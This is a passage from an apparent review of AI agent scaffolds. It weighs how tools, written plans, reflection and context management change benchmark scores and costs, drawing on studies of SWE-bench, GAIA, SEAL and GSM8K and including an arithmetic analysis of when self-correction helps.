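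Measurements of cost are less reliable than they look. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models in three scaffolds (OpenCode, OpenHands and Goose) on 50 command-line tasks. They reported that OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose. But their figures imply that Goose, with Qwen 3.6 Plus, used only about 13,000 tokens per attempt over an average of 18 turns. That is just over 700 tokens per turn, which seems far too low for an agent that sends its instructions and history with every call. Goose's total probably omits most of this resent text. Vats and Golev mention differences in token accounting as one possible contributor. Between OpenCode and OpenHands, whose tokens they counted in the same way, the ratio was only 1.4 to 1.8.

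Arjmandi corrected an error of the same kind. The August 2026 version counted some stored tokens twice and reported that the neutral scaffold cost up to 2.6 times as much per solved task as the developers' own. The September revision withdrew that figure and put the ratio at 1.3 to 1.6 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 1.2 for GPT-5.5. Because 58 runs on the Anthropic account left no usage record, it is unclear which scaffold was cheaper for Claude.

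### How far other comparisons agree

Vats and Golev's accuracy figures support this view. Switching scaffolds changed the success rate by 0 to 8 percentage points, and the 95% interval for the largest gap was 0 to 18 points. But the study used only 50 tasks with one run each, so it could easily have missed a real difference of several points.

Goose and OpenHands also behaved differently despite equal scores. When Goose got stuck, it tended to stop, while OpenHands more often submitted a wrong solution or ran out of turns. Both patterns appeared with both models. A developer who has to check the agent's work may care more about this difference than about a few points of accuracy.

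Dickson (2026), in *A coding agent's harness can triple its cost*, describes HarnessTax, a study from the University of California, Berkeley, and Arena that used seven models, three scaffolds and three attempts at each of 60 tasks. The study also found large differences in cost between scaffolds but differences of only a few points in accuracy.

Arjmandi's near-zero averages are harder to interpret. With Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's scaffold did 9.0 pp worse than the neutral one on 61 tasks from software repositories and 23.7 pp better on 19 programming-contest problems. Across all 80 tasks, these effects nearly cancel, averaging −1.25 pp. A test for a difference in effect between the two task types gave p = 0.003. However, Arjmandi chose this division after seeing the results, and GPT-5.5 showed no such pattern, so the pattern needs to be tested in a new experiment. If it is confirmed, some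 of the "no difference" results in this literature may come from averaging over tasks that favour different scaffolds.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* has the largest set of paired tasks. Its developers ran three open-weight models in three scaffolds on all 642 tasks:

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Pi | OpenCode | Largest paired difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% | 0.9 pp (−0.9 to 2.8) |
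| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% | 1.7 pp (0.3 to 3.2) |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% | 7.5 pp (4.7 to 10.2) |

The differences for GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 are small partly because the benchmark has become easy. Both models solve more than 95% of the tasks, so no scaffold could have raised their scores by more than a few points. Inkling's scores had more room to vary, and it did clearly worse with Pi. On the 51 hardest tasks, it solved 32 with OpenCode and 21 with Pi.

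*SWE-Bench Pro V2* also reports how much of the variation in outcomes each factor explains. The task accounts for 31.7%, the model for 2.65% and the scaffold for 0.29%, while most of the rest is variation between runs. These shares make small effects look even smaller because variance is calculated from squared differences. The best and worst models differ by about 8.5 points when averaged over scaffolds, and the best and worst scaffolds differ by about 3 points when averaged over models. The model's effect is therefore about three times the scaffold's in points, but nine times in share of variance.

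The same caution applies to Exgentic, an IBM study by Bandel and colleagues that compared five agent architectures and five models on six benchmarks. According to *The Scaffolding Myth* (2026), a personal blog post, the choice of model explained 28.2% of the variance in performance and the choice of architecture 0.6%. The model's share is 47 times larger, but variance is based on squared differences, so the typical difference between models is only about 7 times that between architectures. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) also describes the model as the larger influence in Exgentic, but adds that architecture still had important effects for a given model.

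These results conflict with the previous view less than they appear to. Gundlach and colleagues compared performance at a given cost, so they rated a scaffold as better if it achieved the same accuracy for less money. Liu and Han rate such a scaffold as equally accurate and report the saving separately. The 19.4-point leaderboard spread came from uncontrolled submissions, and Liu and Han would expect Freehand's lower costs.

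### What the compared scaffolds have in common

Almost all of these scaffolds provide a working tool-use loop, even mini-SWE-agent with its single bash tool, and most of the tasks involve code. Liu and Han also removed tools from Claude Code and found that Claude Opus 5 still solved 36 or 37 hard tasks without the editing tools and 34 without the shell. In each case, the remaining tools could do much of the same work. Tools can still matter, since an agent that could not read the repository would have little chance of repairing it, and GPT-5's gain of 44 pp on GAIA came from a comparison in which one side had no tools.

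A scaffold that does not connect properly to its environment can lose far more than 5 points. Liu and Han cite a study by Mengyu Zheng and colleagues in which one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one. GPT-6 Astra improved by 36 points on ARC-AGI-3 after it moved to a setup that preserved its reasoning, which is also far more than scores usually vary between runs. The evidence for small differences therefore applies to scaffolds that already work well with the model and the task. According to the blog post on Exgentic, its agents also started each task afresh, so the study could not measure the value of a memory that builds up over many tasks.

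These comparisons also contain little prescribed reasoning. Claude Code encourages the model to keep a to-do list, but its main agent works in an ordinary loop. METR's Triframe is more prescriptive. Before each action, one model call proposes a strategy, several others suggest actions, and another group rates them. The scaffold then carries out the highest-rated action. Using GPT-5, METR compared Triframe with Codex, a much simpler loop, by time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete about half the time. Codex had the longer time horizon in only 14.5% of resampled datasets, which favours Triframe but is not statistically significant. In METR's preliminary measurements, GPT-5 did better with Triframe than with the simple loop, while Claude Opus 4.5 did better with the simple loop.

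## Does the gain come from tools or from structured reasoning?

METR gave GPT-5 tools in both Triframe and Codex, so the result depended mainly on how each scaffold organised the work. The 44-point gain that Zhou and colleagues measured on GAIA is harder to interpret because it combines the effects of the tools and the loop's instructions. To separate these effects, researchers need to test the model with neither, with each alone, and with both, but most studies test only two or three of these four arrangements.

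### The two-by-two design

The design varies tools and prescribed steps independently:

| | No prescribed steps | Prescribed steps |
|---|---|---|
| **No tools** | A: direct prompting | B: chain-of-thought prompting |
| **Tools** | C: plain tool calling | D: tool-use loop, plan-then-execute and similar structures |

If each letter also stands for the percentage of tasks solved, then:

tool effect = C − A

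structure effect = B − A

interaction = D − C − B + A

These three add up to D − A, the total gain. The interaction is what the combination adds beyond the separate effects. It is positive if, for example, a plan helps a model search for the right things, and negative if tools and steps fix the same failures, because whichever is added second has fewer failures left to fix.

Most studies leave out C, plain tool calling, in which the prompt does not tell the model to think before each action, write a plan or review its work. A model trained to use tools can decide for itself whether to do these things. A study that compares only A and D therefore cannot show whether the prescribed steps contributed anything.

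### What the GAIA scores can show

Zhou and colleagues tested A, B and several versions of D. The table shows the percentage of tasks each model solved on GAIA and on SEAL, the set of questions about recent events.

| Model | GAIA, direct | GAIA, chain-of-thought | GAIA, tool-use loop | SEAL, direct | SEAL, chain-of-thought | SEAL, tool-use loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 28 | 40 | 72 | 16 | 34 | 28 |
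| Gemini 3 Flash | 44 | 54 | 70 | 22 | 62 | 62 |
| Qwen3-Max | 18 | 44 | 56 | 10 | 40 | 30 |
| Qwen3-30B | 12 | 28 | 28 | 6 | 28 | 12 |

On GAIA, step-by-step reasoning without tools raises GPT-5's score from 28% to 40%, a structure effect of 12 pp. Adding tools raises it another 32 pp, to 72%. The tool effect and the interaction both depend on GPT-5's score with plain tool calling, which is missing. If that score were 60%, the tool effect would be 32 pp and the interaction zero, so the gains from tools and steps would add up. If it were 72%, the tool effect would be 44 pp and the interaction −12 pp, which would mean that prescribed steps help GPT-5 only when it has no tools. If it were 45%, tools would help GPT-5 much less without the steps than with them.

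A score near 72% seems most likely, because GPT-5 would probably follow the loop's few instructions even without the prompt. Those instructions are to think about what to do next, use a tool if needed and answer once it has enough information.

But access to tools does not guarantee a gain. ReCode has the same search engine and interpreter as the loop, yet GPT-5 solved only 38% with it, slightly less than with chain-of-thought prompting and no tools. GPT-5 solved 68% with plan-then-execute and 58% with reflection. With the same tools, the choice of structure changed its score by up to 34 percentage points. ReCode searched only once on the *Magda M.* question, which suggests that a structure can limit the benefit of a search engine by making it awkward to search again.

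Tools also account for less of the gain in weaker models. Chain-of-thought prompting alone achieved 27% of the loop's gain for GPT-5, 38% for Gemini, 68% for Qwen3-Max and all of it for Qwen3-30B. These shares are rough because each score comes from 50 questions, but they show that a gain on a benchmark designed for tool use doesn't necessarily come from the tools.

*Task Alignment Outweighs Framework Choice in Scientific LLM Agents* provides some evidence on the missing arrangement, because it compares ReAct with plain tool calling. It tests agents in four expert-designed environments, covering molecular dynamics, machine learning, catalysis and spectroscopy. Success depended mainly on how well the available tools fitted the task, and the choice between the two frameworks made little difference. When the fit was poor, a more sophisticated framework could not make up for it, and when the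 model already knew enough about the subject, the framework mostly added overhead.

The study measured this fit by embedding similarity, which converts two texts into lists of numbers and calculates how close they are in meaning. The measure is rough because a tool's description can closely match a task even if the tool returns the wrong data. The relationship may also partly reflect differences in difficulty between the environments. But the finding that ReAct and plain tool calling performed similarly does not depend on this measure. That finding supports the guess that GPT-5 would have scored well on GAIA without the loop's instructions.

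### Why SEAL does not fit

On SEAL, chain-of-thought prompting gained 18 pp for GPT-5, 40 pp for Gemini, 30 pp for Qwen3-Max and 22 pp for Qwen3-30B. These gains came without search, even though SEAL should be a clear example of an information gap, since a model cannot know about events after its training data ends. Chain-of-thought prompting equalled the tool-use loop for Gemini and beat it for the other three models. Only GPT-5 did better with a tool-using structure than with chain-of-thought prompting, solving 48% with plan-then-execute.

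Telling a model to think step by step gives it no new information, so the models must have known more of the answers than their direct-prompting scores suggest. This is plausible if the questions came from *SealQA*, as they probably did. The answers to 58.7% of its questions last changed before 2024, and only 25.2% have answers that typically change within a year. *SealQA* classifies 72.4% of its questions as requiring advanced reasoning, such as combining several facts or counting items. A model could know every fact needed for such a question and still get it wrong by answering too quickly.

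Search may also have helped less than expected because the questions are designed to produce misleading search results. *SealQA* reports that DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on the 254 SEAL-Hard questions fell from 22.4% to 11.0% when search results were added to its prompt. The loss was largest on questions whose answers never change, from 32.9% to 15.2%. Accuracy rose slightly on questions whose answers change quickly, from 6.2% to 7.8%. The search results therefore seem to have replaced correct answers that the model already had.

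Even when its prompt included only documents that supported the correct answer, GPT-4.1 answered just 48.0% of the questions correctly. To fill an information gap, a model must find the fact and then use it properly, and a search engine directly helps only with finding it.

However, better search can produce a large gain on these questions. GPT-5 answered 37.8% of SEAL-Hard correctly without search and 63.8% with ChatGPT's built-in search. This is close to the missing comparison between A and C and gives a tool effect of 26 percentage points. Part of that gain could come from contamination, because the questions were already public and the developers could not prevent GPT-5 from finding them online. But it suggests that the tool-use loop's weak result had more to do with its search tool, or with how GPT-5 used it, than with a lack of useful information to find.

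Some of the gain from chain-of-thought prompting may come from dropping the direct prompt's instruction to answer concisely. Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-5 scored 16% with direct prompting and 34% with chain-of-thought prompting, but they do not say whether their questions came from SEAL-Hard or from SEAL-0, a harder subset of 111 questions. Without search, GPT-5 has scored 37.8% on SEAL-Hard and 15.3% on SEAL-0. If they used SEAL-Hard, the direct score is far below normal, and the instruction probably suppressed reasoning that GPT-5 would otherwise have done. If they used SEAL-0, the direct score looks normal and the chain-of-thought score looks surprisingly high.

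Grading alone is unlikely to explain the pattern. The same program graded SEAL and Natural Questions, where chain-of-thought prompting lowered the scores of GPT-5 and Gemini. A grader that favoured longer answers should have raised both sets of scores. Rerunning the direct prompt without the words "and concisely" would be an easy way to test how much the wording matters.

On this evidence, the information-gap explanation fits GPT-5's results on GAIA well but accounts for only part of the gain on SEAL. Three of the four models got their best SEAL score without outside information.

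### Tools that bring facts and tools that bring computation

A search engine can supply a fact that appears nowhere in the model's context or training, whereas a calculator can only work out what follows from numbers the model already has. The model could in principle reach the calculator's result in writing, but it might make a mistake. Some tools both calculate and supply new information. When a coding agent runs a test in an unfamiliar repository, the computer carries out the calculation and the agent learns how the software behaves.

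The effect of computation alone is easiest to see when the model has no search engine. In *Code-Enabled Language Models Can Outperform Reasoning Models on Diverse Tasks*, Zhang, Colas and colleagues (2025) tested four models without extended built-in reasoning. They gave each model a Python interpreter and up to ten turns to use it. The eight tasks included competition mathematics, logic puzzles, correcting typos and writing text under strict constraints.

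Without worked examples, the interpreter raised the average score only from 46.6 to 48.3, but this average combines large gains and losses on different tasks. The average score rose from 35.0% to 47.9% on AIME problems and from 26.5% to 41.9% on Collie, where a model has to write text that meets exact requirements. The interpreter helps on Collie because a short program can check whether each sentence ends with the required word. Scores fell on reading comprehension and typo correction, where there is little to compute.

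Zhang, Colas and colleagues also tested giving the model two worked examples per task. The model first attempted five practice problems, and the researchers chose the two attempts that most helped it solve the others. They tested two of the models with code only, examples only, both, and neither. The table shows averages over the eight tasks. The code-only averages were calculated from the published scores for each task.

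| Arrangement | DeepSeek V3 | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Neither code nor examples | 44.7 | 47.6 |
| Examples only | 50.1 | 53.5 |
| Code only | 50.6 | 50.5 |
| Code and examples | 70.1 | 68.0 |

For DeepSeek V3, code alone added 5.9 points and examples alone added 5.4, but using both added 25.4. The interaction between them therefore accounted for 14.1 points, more than half of the total gain. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the interaction accounted for 11.6 of 20.4 points.

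In the Countdown task, code helped Gemini only when it was also given examples. The model has to combine the numbers from 1 to 10, using each exactly once, to reach a target. Gemini solved 36.8% of these problems by reasoning in text, 38.9% with examples, 27.4% with code, and 98.9% with both code and examples. A program can search through many combinations, but a model first has to think of writing such a program and get it to work. The examples probably gave it an approach it could reuse.

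These figures do not measure the structure effect as defined above, because worked examples are not the same as a prescribed order of steps. But they do show that the gain may not come from tools or structure alone. When the interaction is this large, most of the gain depends on having both, so a researcher who removes either one will conclude that it was essential.

### Structure that adds no information

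If prescribed reasoning has value of its own, it should help even when the scaffold adds no facts and no computation. *Eliciting Reasoning in Language Models with Cognitive Tools* (Ebouky, Bartezzaghi and Rigotti, 2025) comes close to testing this. Its four "cognitive tools" are extra calls to the same model, each with its own prompt. One breaks the question down, one recalls similar solved problems, one checks the reasoning so far, and one finds the first mistake and suggests another approach. The model chooses which tools to use and when, so the scaffold provides reasoning steps but does not fix their order.

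With these tools, GPT-4.1 improved from 26.7% to 43.3% on the 2024 AIME, close to the 44.6% of o1-preview, an early model with built-in reasoning. That is a gain of only five problems out of 30, but two other models showed similar gains when Ebouky and colleagues averaged over repeated runs. Llama 3.3 70B rose from 13.1% to 29.8% and Qwen2.5-32B from 17.2% to 32.1%, while two smaller models gained 2 to 3 points.

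These gains do not come purely from structure, because the system could also write and run Python code. In the paper's worked example, Llama 3.1 8B had to find the greatest common divisor of 3339, 2961 and 1491. Working in text, it made a subtraction error and answered 3. With the cognitive tools, it broke the problem down and then ran a short program, which returned the correct answer, 21. Breaking the problem down may have led the model to write code, but Python did the arithmetic. Ebouky and colleagues report no AIME scores without code, so it is unclear how much of the gain would remain.

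Two further results suggest that the reasoning steps were not the main cause of the gain. On a separate set of 50 math problems, Llama 3.3 70B solved 52.8% without help and between 74.9% and 79.5% with only one of the four cognitive tools. Because such different tools produced similar gains, the gains may come from what the setups had in common, including the general instructions and probably the option to write code.

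The second result comes from cognitive prompting, an older method that lists eight reasoning steps in a fixed order in one prompt and provides no tools. It raised Llama 3.3 70B's score to 66.0% on the same problems but changed the other three models' scores by less than 3 points in either direction. This measures the effect of structured reasoning fairly directly, and for most of these models the effect was close to zero. None of the four had extended built-in reasoning, so they had more to gain from such instructions than most current models do.

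### When a tool call is not needed

A tool gives the model extra work even when it provides neither facts nor useful computation. The model has to decide whether to call it, write the request in the right format and fit the result into its reasoning. In *Are Tools All We Need?*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) measured how this extra work affects scores on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, by adding one part of the tool-use process at a time. They started with chain-of-thought prompting, switched to a prompt in the style used for tool calls, let the model call a calculator that returned a meaningless placeholder, and finally connected a real calculator. The table shows how each addition changed the score, averaged over the original problems and versions with irrelevant text added.

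| Addition | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-32B | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-call style of prompt | −0.6 pp | −12.8 pp | −4.0 pp |
| Calls to a dummy calculator | −54.2 pp | −27.6 pp | −37.9 pp |
| Real calculator results | +21.4 pp | +24.8 pp | +27.8 pp |
| Total | −33.4 pp | −15.6 pp | −14.1 pp |

All three models did worse with a working calculator than with none. The working calculator did help compared with a dummy one, but mostly on problems that the models could already solve. GPT-4.1-mini solved 780 problems with the working calculator that it had got wrong with the dummy, and it also solved 744 of those (95%) with chain-of-thought prompting.

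The middle rows probably exaggerate both the harm from calling tools and the benefit of real results. A calculator that returns a placeholder is worse than no calculator, because the model may wait for a number that never comes or build on a useless reply. Connecting the real calculator then undoes harm that the experiment caused. The total is unaffected, since it compares a working tool with no tool.

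In tests by Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, GPT-4.1-mini scored 93.2% on the original problems without the calculator and 75.4% with it, a larger gap than on the altered versions. Distracting text therefore did not cause the loss, although the paper presents it as a weakness under distraction. The most common failure was stopping after too few calculations. A small added classifier that could make Qwen3-4B continue raised its score from 50.6% to 69.1% on a set of test problems, which supports this explanation. The classifier helped the two stronger models much less.

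On HotpotQA, where the tools searched text that was already in the prompt, the loss was only 0.6 to 2.5 percentage points. The tools brought in no outside facts in either experiment, so the results do not contradict the gains on GAIA. All three models are small or old, and newer models have had much more training in tool use, so the size of the loss may be different for them.

Extra tools can be wasteful for web agents too. *The Tool Illusion* (2026) used WebArena, a benchmark built around mock websites, to test three frameworks that add ready-made functions to an agent that can already operate a browser. The functions generally increased token use, especially in a framework with a very large library of them. With one framework, the agent took fewer steps on some tasks, but the functions were often too complex or too specific to use reliably elsewhere. The functions were shortcuts to pages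 the agent could already reach by clicking, so they gave it no new information.

### Keeping information within reach

A tool result helps only while it is still in the model's context. Context management therefore affects what information the model has, even though it adds no tools and prescribes no reasoning.

Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, tested this by giving Qwen3.6-35B-A3B a very small context window. The control version of the scaffold kept the whole conversation and ended the run when it no longer fit. Once the prompt filled half the window, the other version kept the four newest tool results intact and cut older ones to their beginning and end. In one run, it reduced a result from 26,684 characters to 512.

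Shortening old results in the conversation raised the number of complete solutions from 43 to 72 on 169 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with a window of 20,480 tokens. The modified scaffold solved 34 tasks that the control missed and missed 5 that the control solved, an imbalance too large to attribute to chance. With a window of 43,008 tokens, the number rose from 76 to 87. With 262,144 tokens, the conversation had enough room and the benefit disappeared, with 102 solutions for the control and 101 for the modified scaffold. At the smallest window, shortening recovered about half of the solutions the control lost by not having the largest window.

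In the smallest window, the control often ran out of space while the model was still reading code, before it had changed anything. The modified scaffold made about twice as many model calls in total, mainly because its runs lasted longer. The same settings also helped three other models, including Devstral, which went from 22 solutions to 53.

However, Lewis changed more than the context. The modified scaffold also warned the model when it repeated a failing action, and corrected or blocked a few kinds of faulty command. These additions may explain why the share of required tests that passed on another benchmark, FeatureBench, rose from 23.9% to 30.7% even though the context window was almost never full. The control was also unusually strict, because it ended the run when the window filled, while many scaffolds summarise or delete old messages.

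*An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* isolates context management better, because it holds the agent's loop fixed and varies planning, tools and context separately. It compares five ways of managing context at four window sizes. Context management helped more with smaller windows, and most of the benefit came from preventing runs from failing when the context overflowed. The agents could work for longer but otherwise behaved much as before.

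## What planning and reflection add to a tool-use loop

A plan organises an agent's work before it starts, and reflection checks the work afterwards. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 scored no higher on GAIA with either one than with a plain tool-use loop. But their versions of planning and reflection differ from the loop in several ways. Experiments that add only planning or review to the loop show the effect of each more clearly.

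### What a written plan can do

During a long task, an agent's context fills up with file contents, search results and error messages, and the original request moves further back. A scaffold can counter this by repeating a short written plan before every model call. The plan reminds the model of the goal, divides the work into parts and shows which parts remain. This can also help the model decide when to stop. A capable model may do all this in its own reasoning, so a planning component adds only what the model would not have done itself.

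*An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* measured what planning adds in four models. With planning on, the prompt includes an instruction to write a plan before the first action, and the model can revise the plan at any time. The scaffold shows the model the current plan at every turn. With planning off, the scaffold drops the instructions, reminders and planning tool, and everything else stays the same. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved and the cost per task, first without planning and then with it.

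| Model | SWE-bench Verified | Cost | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 13.6 → 25.2 | $0.02 → $0.09 | 9.0 → 13.5 | $0.08 → $0.14 |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 46.6 → 44.0 | $0.25 → $0.34 | 28.1 → 28.1 | $0.38 → $0.28 |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 67.8 → 65.8 | $3.31 → $2.33 | 46.1 → 44.9 | $2.52 → $2.43 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 69.0 → 68.6 | $4.65 → $3.14 | 39.3 → 37.1 | $3.71 → $2.22 |

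The study concludes that planning makes weaker models more accurate and stronger models cheaper to run. With planning, the weakest model's success rate on SWE-bench rose by 11.6 percentage points, the only statistically significant difference in success. The two strongest models cost about 30% less to run on SWE-bench with planning.

The plan mainly kept the weakest model from stopping early. Without a plan, its median run on SWE-bench lasted 5 turns, and 69% of its runs ended before it had edited any file. With a plan, the median run lasted 40 turns, and 28% ended without an edit. A simple instruction to keep going might have had some of the same effect, but the study did not test one.

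The stronger models, by contrast, kept checking their work after they had finished an edit, and a plan helped them stop. With planning, Nemotron-3 550B's median run fell from 108 turns to 74, mostly because it did less checking. Some of that checking may have been useful, since the three larger models solved slightly fewer tasks with planning in five of the six comparisons and the same number in the sixth. But each setting was run only once, and chance could account for drops this small.

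### When the plan is wrong

An agent with a fixed plan may keep trying a step that cannot work, and each failed attempt adds misleading text to its context.

In *SGG-ReflAct*, Jung and Jung (2026) tested an agent that wrote a fixed plan on its first turn and then followed it. In ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments, this agent did worse than an ordinary tool-use loop with all three models: 54.0% vs. 59.2% for GPT-4o, 36.0% vs. 40.8% for GPT-4o-mini, and 11.8% vs. 18.5% for Llama-3.1-8B. On simulated household tasks, the plan made almost no difference.

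A plan helped more when the model had to refer to it at every step. Jung and Jung started with a loop in which Llama-3.1-8B compared its current situation with the final goal before each action. The loop solved 25.6% of the science tasks. Adding a four-part plan to the context raised the score to 27.5%, only four more tasks out of 211. Telling the model to name the part it was working on and compare its situation with that part raised the score to 33.6%.

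This instruction also reduced the number of impossible actions. In the original loop, the environment rejected 14.5% of Llama's actions in the first third of a task and 71.4% in the last third, because early mistakes led to later ones. When Llama checked itself against the current part of the plan, the rejection rate in the last third fell to 49.7%.

Even a plan that the model follows closely can leave out a necessary step. For melting tasks, some plans included "change its state to liquid", which restates the task without mentioning heat. Llama earned partial credit on 14 of the 18 freezing and melting tasks but completed none of them. Jung and Jung then had the models compare several possible plans, which took up to 42 calls per task. This did worse than writing a single plan in all nine combinations of model and benchmark, probably because the models judged the plans without trying anything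 in the environment. Telling the planner to include the physical operation worked better for GPT-4o, which gained up to 16.7 points on the tasks that needed one. With the same instruction and a single plan, Llama lost 5.6 points on those tasks.

These models are old, and each result comes from one run. Newer models probably write better plans, but they would still have to plan before seeing what the environment contains.

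### Planning compared with other components

Hu and colleagues compared planning with other components by adding them one at a time to mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold. They used all 200 tasks of ProgramBench, in which the agent can run an existing program but has to write its own version from scratch. The agent's score depends on the share of tests that its version passes.

The planning component was a to-do list of up to ten items, with reminders when the model had not updated it for several turns. Two other components used subagents, which are separate runs of the model that start with an empty history, work on part of the task and report back. The general subagents had roles such as architecture design and code generation. The task-specific ones studied the existing program's behaviour, compared its output with the new version's, and reviewed the finished work.

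| Component added | Score, Qwen3.7-Max | Score, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Input tokens, Qwen | Input tokens, DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-specific subagents | +5.91 | +4.46 | +7% | −10% |
| Structured file tools | +4.57 | +3.54 | +8% | +19% |
| To-do list (planning) | small gain | small gain | +21% | +4% |
| General subagents | loss | loss | +10% | +52% |
| Context compression | −4.86 | −3.85 | −54% | −77% |
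| All components | +7.37 | +6.21 | +16% | +7% |

Hu and colleagues turned off built-in reasoning in both models, which should have left more for a planning component to do. The gains from planning were still small and could be due to chance, since each setting was run only once. The larger effects are more convincing because they have the same direction and a similar size in both models.

Both kinds of subagents divided the work in the same way, but the task-specific ones helped and the others did harm, so dividing a task is not enough by itself. The task-specific subagents gave the main agent information it needed about the program it was copying, whereas a general architecture report might contain little that the main agent couldn't have worked out. Hu and colleagues designed the task-specific subagents for this benchmark, so the gain may not carry over to other work.

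Individual runs show how better exploration helped. When copying jq, a data-processing tool, mini-SWE-agent ran the original program 133 times and passed 25% of the tests, while the agent with all the components ran it 43 times and passed 68%. When copying a calendar program, mini-SWE-agent ran the original only 3 times and passed 62%, while the agent with all the components ran it 45 times and passed 75%.

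Context compression helped Lewis's agents because their context windows were so small that runs would have ended without it. Hu and colleagues' agents had a budget of 350,000 tokens, so compression mostly removed requirements and debugging details that they had room to keep. These agents also took 41% and 62% fewer steps with compression, so they may have lost points by stopping too early.

### The arithmetic of reflection

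A review can repair a wrong answer, but it can also break a right one. Its effect on the score depends on how often it does each and on how many answers were right at the start:

net change = (share wrong × share repaired) − (share right × share broken)

Suppose that a review repairs 30% of wrong answers and breaks 5% of right ones. A model that starts at 50% gains 12.5 pp (0.5 × 30 − 0.5 × 5). A model that starts at 90% loses 1.5 pp (0.1 × 30 − 0.9 × 5), because it has few wrong answers to repair and many right ones to break. The gain is zero when

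share right = share repaired / (share repaired + share broken)

which is about 86% in this example. For the stronger model to benefit, the review would have to break fewer than 3.3% of its right answers.

Reflection needs a signal that an attempt is wrong. Without one, the model cannot target its changes at the wrong answers. If it changed yes-or-no answers at random, it would change the same share of right answers as wrong ones, and any model that started above 50% accuracy would become less accurate.

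In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) measured these shares by asking 29 open-weight models to reconsider their answers without new evidence. The tests were GSM8K (grade-school math), BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) and Corr2Cause (whether a causal claim follows from given correlations). The table shows some of the results, with the missing percentages calculated from Zhang's counts.

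| Model and test | Right at first | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers broken | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17.4% | 35.0% | 19.1% | +25.5 pp |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, Corr2Cause | 66.6% | 40.1% | 3.3% | +11.2 pp |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, GSM8K | 79.5% | 48.1% | 4.2% | +6.5 pp |
| Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ | 89.3% | 35.0% | 5.4% | −1.1 pp |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, GSM8K | 92.5% | 27.3% | 2.5% | −0.3 pp |

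The two Llama models corrected the same share of their wrong answers. The smaller one changed right answers to wrong ones far more often, but still gained 25.5 points because it started with so few right answers. Its starting score is suspiciously low for grade-school math, so the second pass may have let it work through steps it had skipped the first time.

Across the study, reconsidering lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause. Zhang tried five wordings of the request on BoolQ with 11 models, and all five lowered average accuracy. A neutral request lowered it least, while stronger encouragement to switch made more correct answers wrong than wrong answers correct.

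A model that reviews its own answers cautiously avoids breaking correct ones but may fix none of the wrong ones. OLMo-3-7B solved 533 of 1,319 GSM8K problems and was then asked to keep or change each answer. The same 533 were correct afterwards. The model explicitly chose to keep its answer in 869 cases, and the scaffold kept it by default in another 432.

### Self-correction without outside feedback

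Early work on reflection reported large gains, but researchers soon questioned them. In 2023, Jie Huang and colleagues found that models often failed to improve their reasoning without outside feedback. According to *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026), some reported gains had relied on the correct answers to guide revision. A scaffold that stops revising as soon as an answer is right never turns a right answer wrong, but it can't be used on questions whose answers are unknown. In a 2024 survey, Ryo Kamoi and colleagues argued that impractical set-ups and unfair comparisons had led the field to overstate how well self-correction works.

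Models seem to struggle to correct themselves largely because they have trouble finding their mistakes. *AhaPro* (2026) cites a 2024 finding by Gladys Tyen and colleagues that models corrected their reasoning better when told where the error was. More rounds of review did not solve this problem in *Can Large Language Models Self-Correct in Medical Question Answering?* (2026), where accuracy levelled off or fluctuated as GPT-4o and its smaller version reviewed their answers up to ten times.

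Models with built-in reasoning have often checked an answer before a scaffold asks them to. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) found that about 85% to 95% of these checks in Qwen3-8B only confirmed an earlier step. A further review may therefore repeat work the model has already done. The remaining errors may also be harder to fix. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) cites a finding by Li that weaker models repair a larger share of their own errors than stronger ones. If that holds generally, a stronger model has fewer errors to repair and also repairs a smaller share of them.

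Three of the five results in the table from Zhang come from reasoning models, and two of those are clear gains. But the study limited how much some models could reason. Phi-4-reasoning-plus had 1,024 tokens to reason on GSM8K, and about half of its first attempts reached that limit before they finished. A second pass lets the model reason for longer and also gives it a chance to find mistakes, and the scores don't show how much each contributes.

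Stav and colleagues found that reflection worked best when the model could easily check an answer. Their clearest example is SAT, in which a model must choose true or false for each variable so that a logical formula is true. Finding the right combination is hard, but checking one only requires putting the values into the formula. A second pass raised the share of formulas solved from 35% to 65% for Mistral Large, from 76% to 94% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 97% to 100% for Gemini 3 Pro. No model changed a right answer to a wrong one on more than 2.1% of all tasks.

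The gains were smaller on questions whose answers were hard to check. On a set of expert-level multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, Gemini 2.5 Pro improved only from 34.2% to 35.4%. It corrected 16% of its wrong answers but changed 27% of its right answers to wrong ones, which suggests that many of the changes were guesses. Accuracy rose only because about two thirds of its initial answers were wrong. On a set of open-ended reasoning problems, Gemini 3 Pro improved from 80.9% to 82.3%. It changed very few right answers to wrong ones, but it also corrected few wrong answers.

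Reflection can lower an agent's score if the model treats every request to review its work as a request to change it. In Codenames, where a player gives one-word clues to a partner, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its clue in about 99% of turns when asked to review it, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89.

### Correcting a draft or solving the problem again

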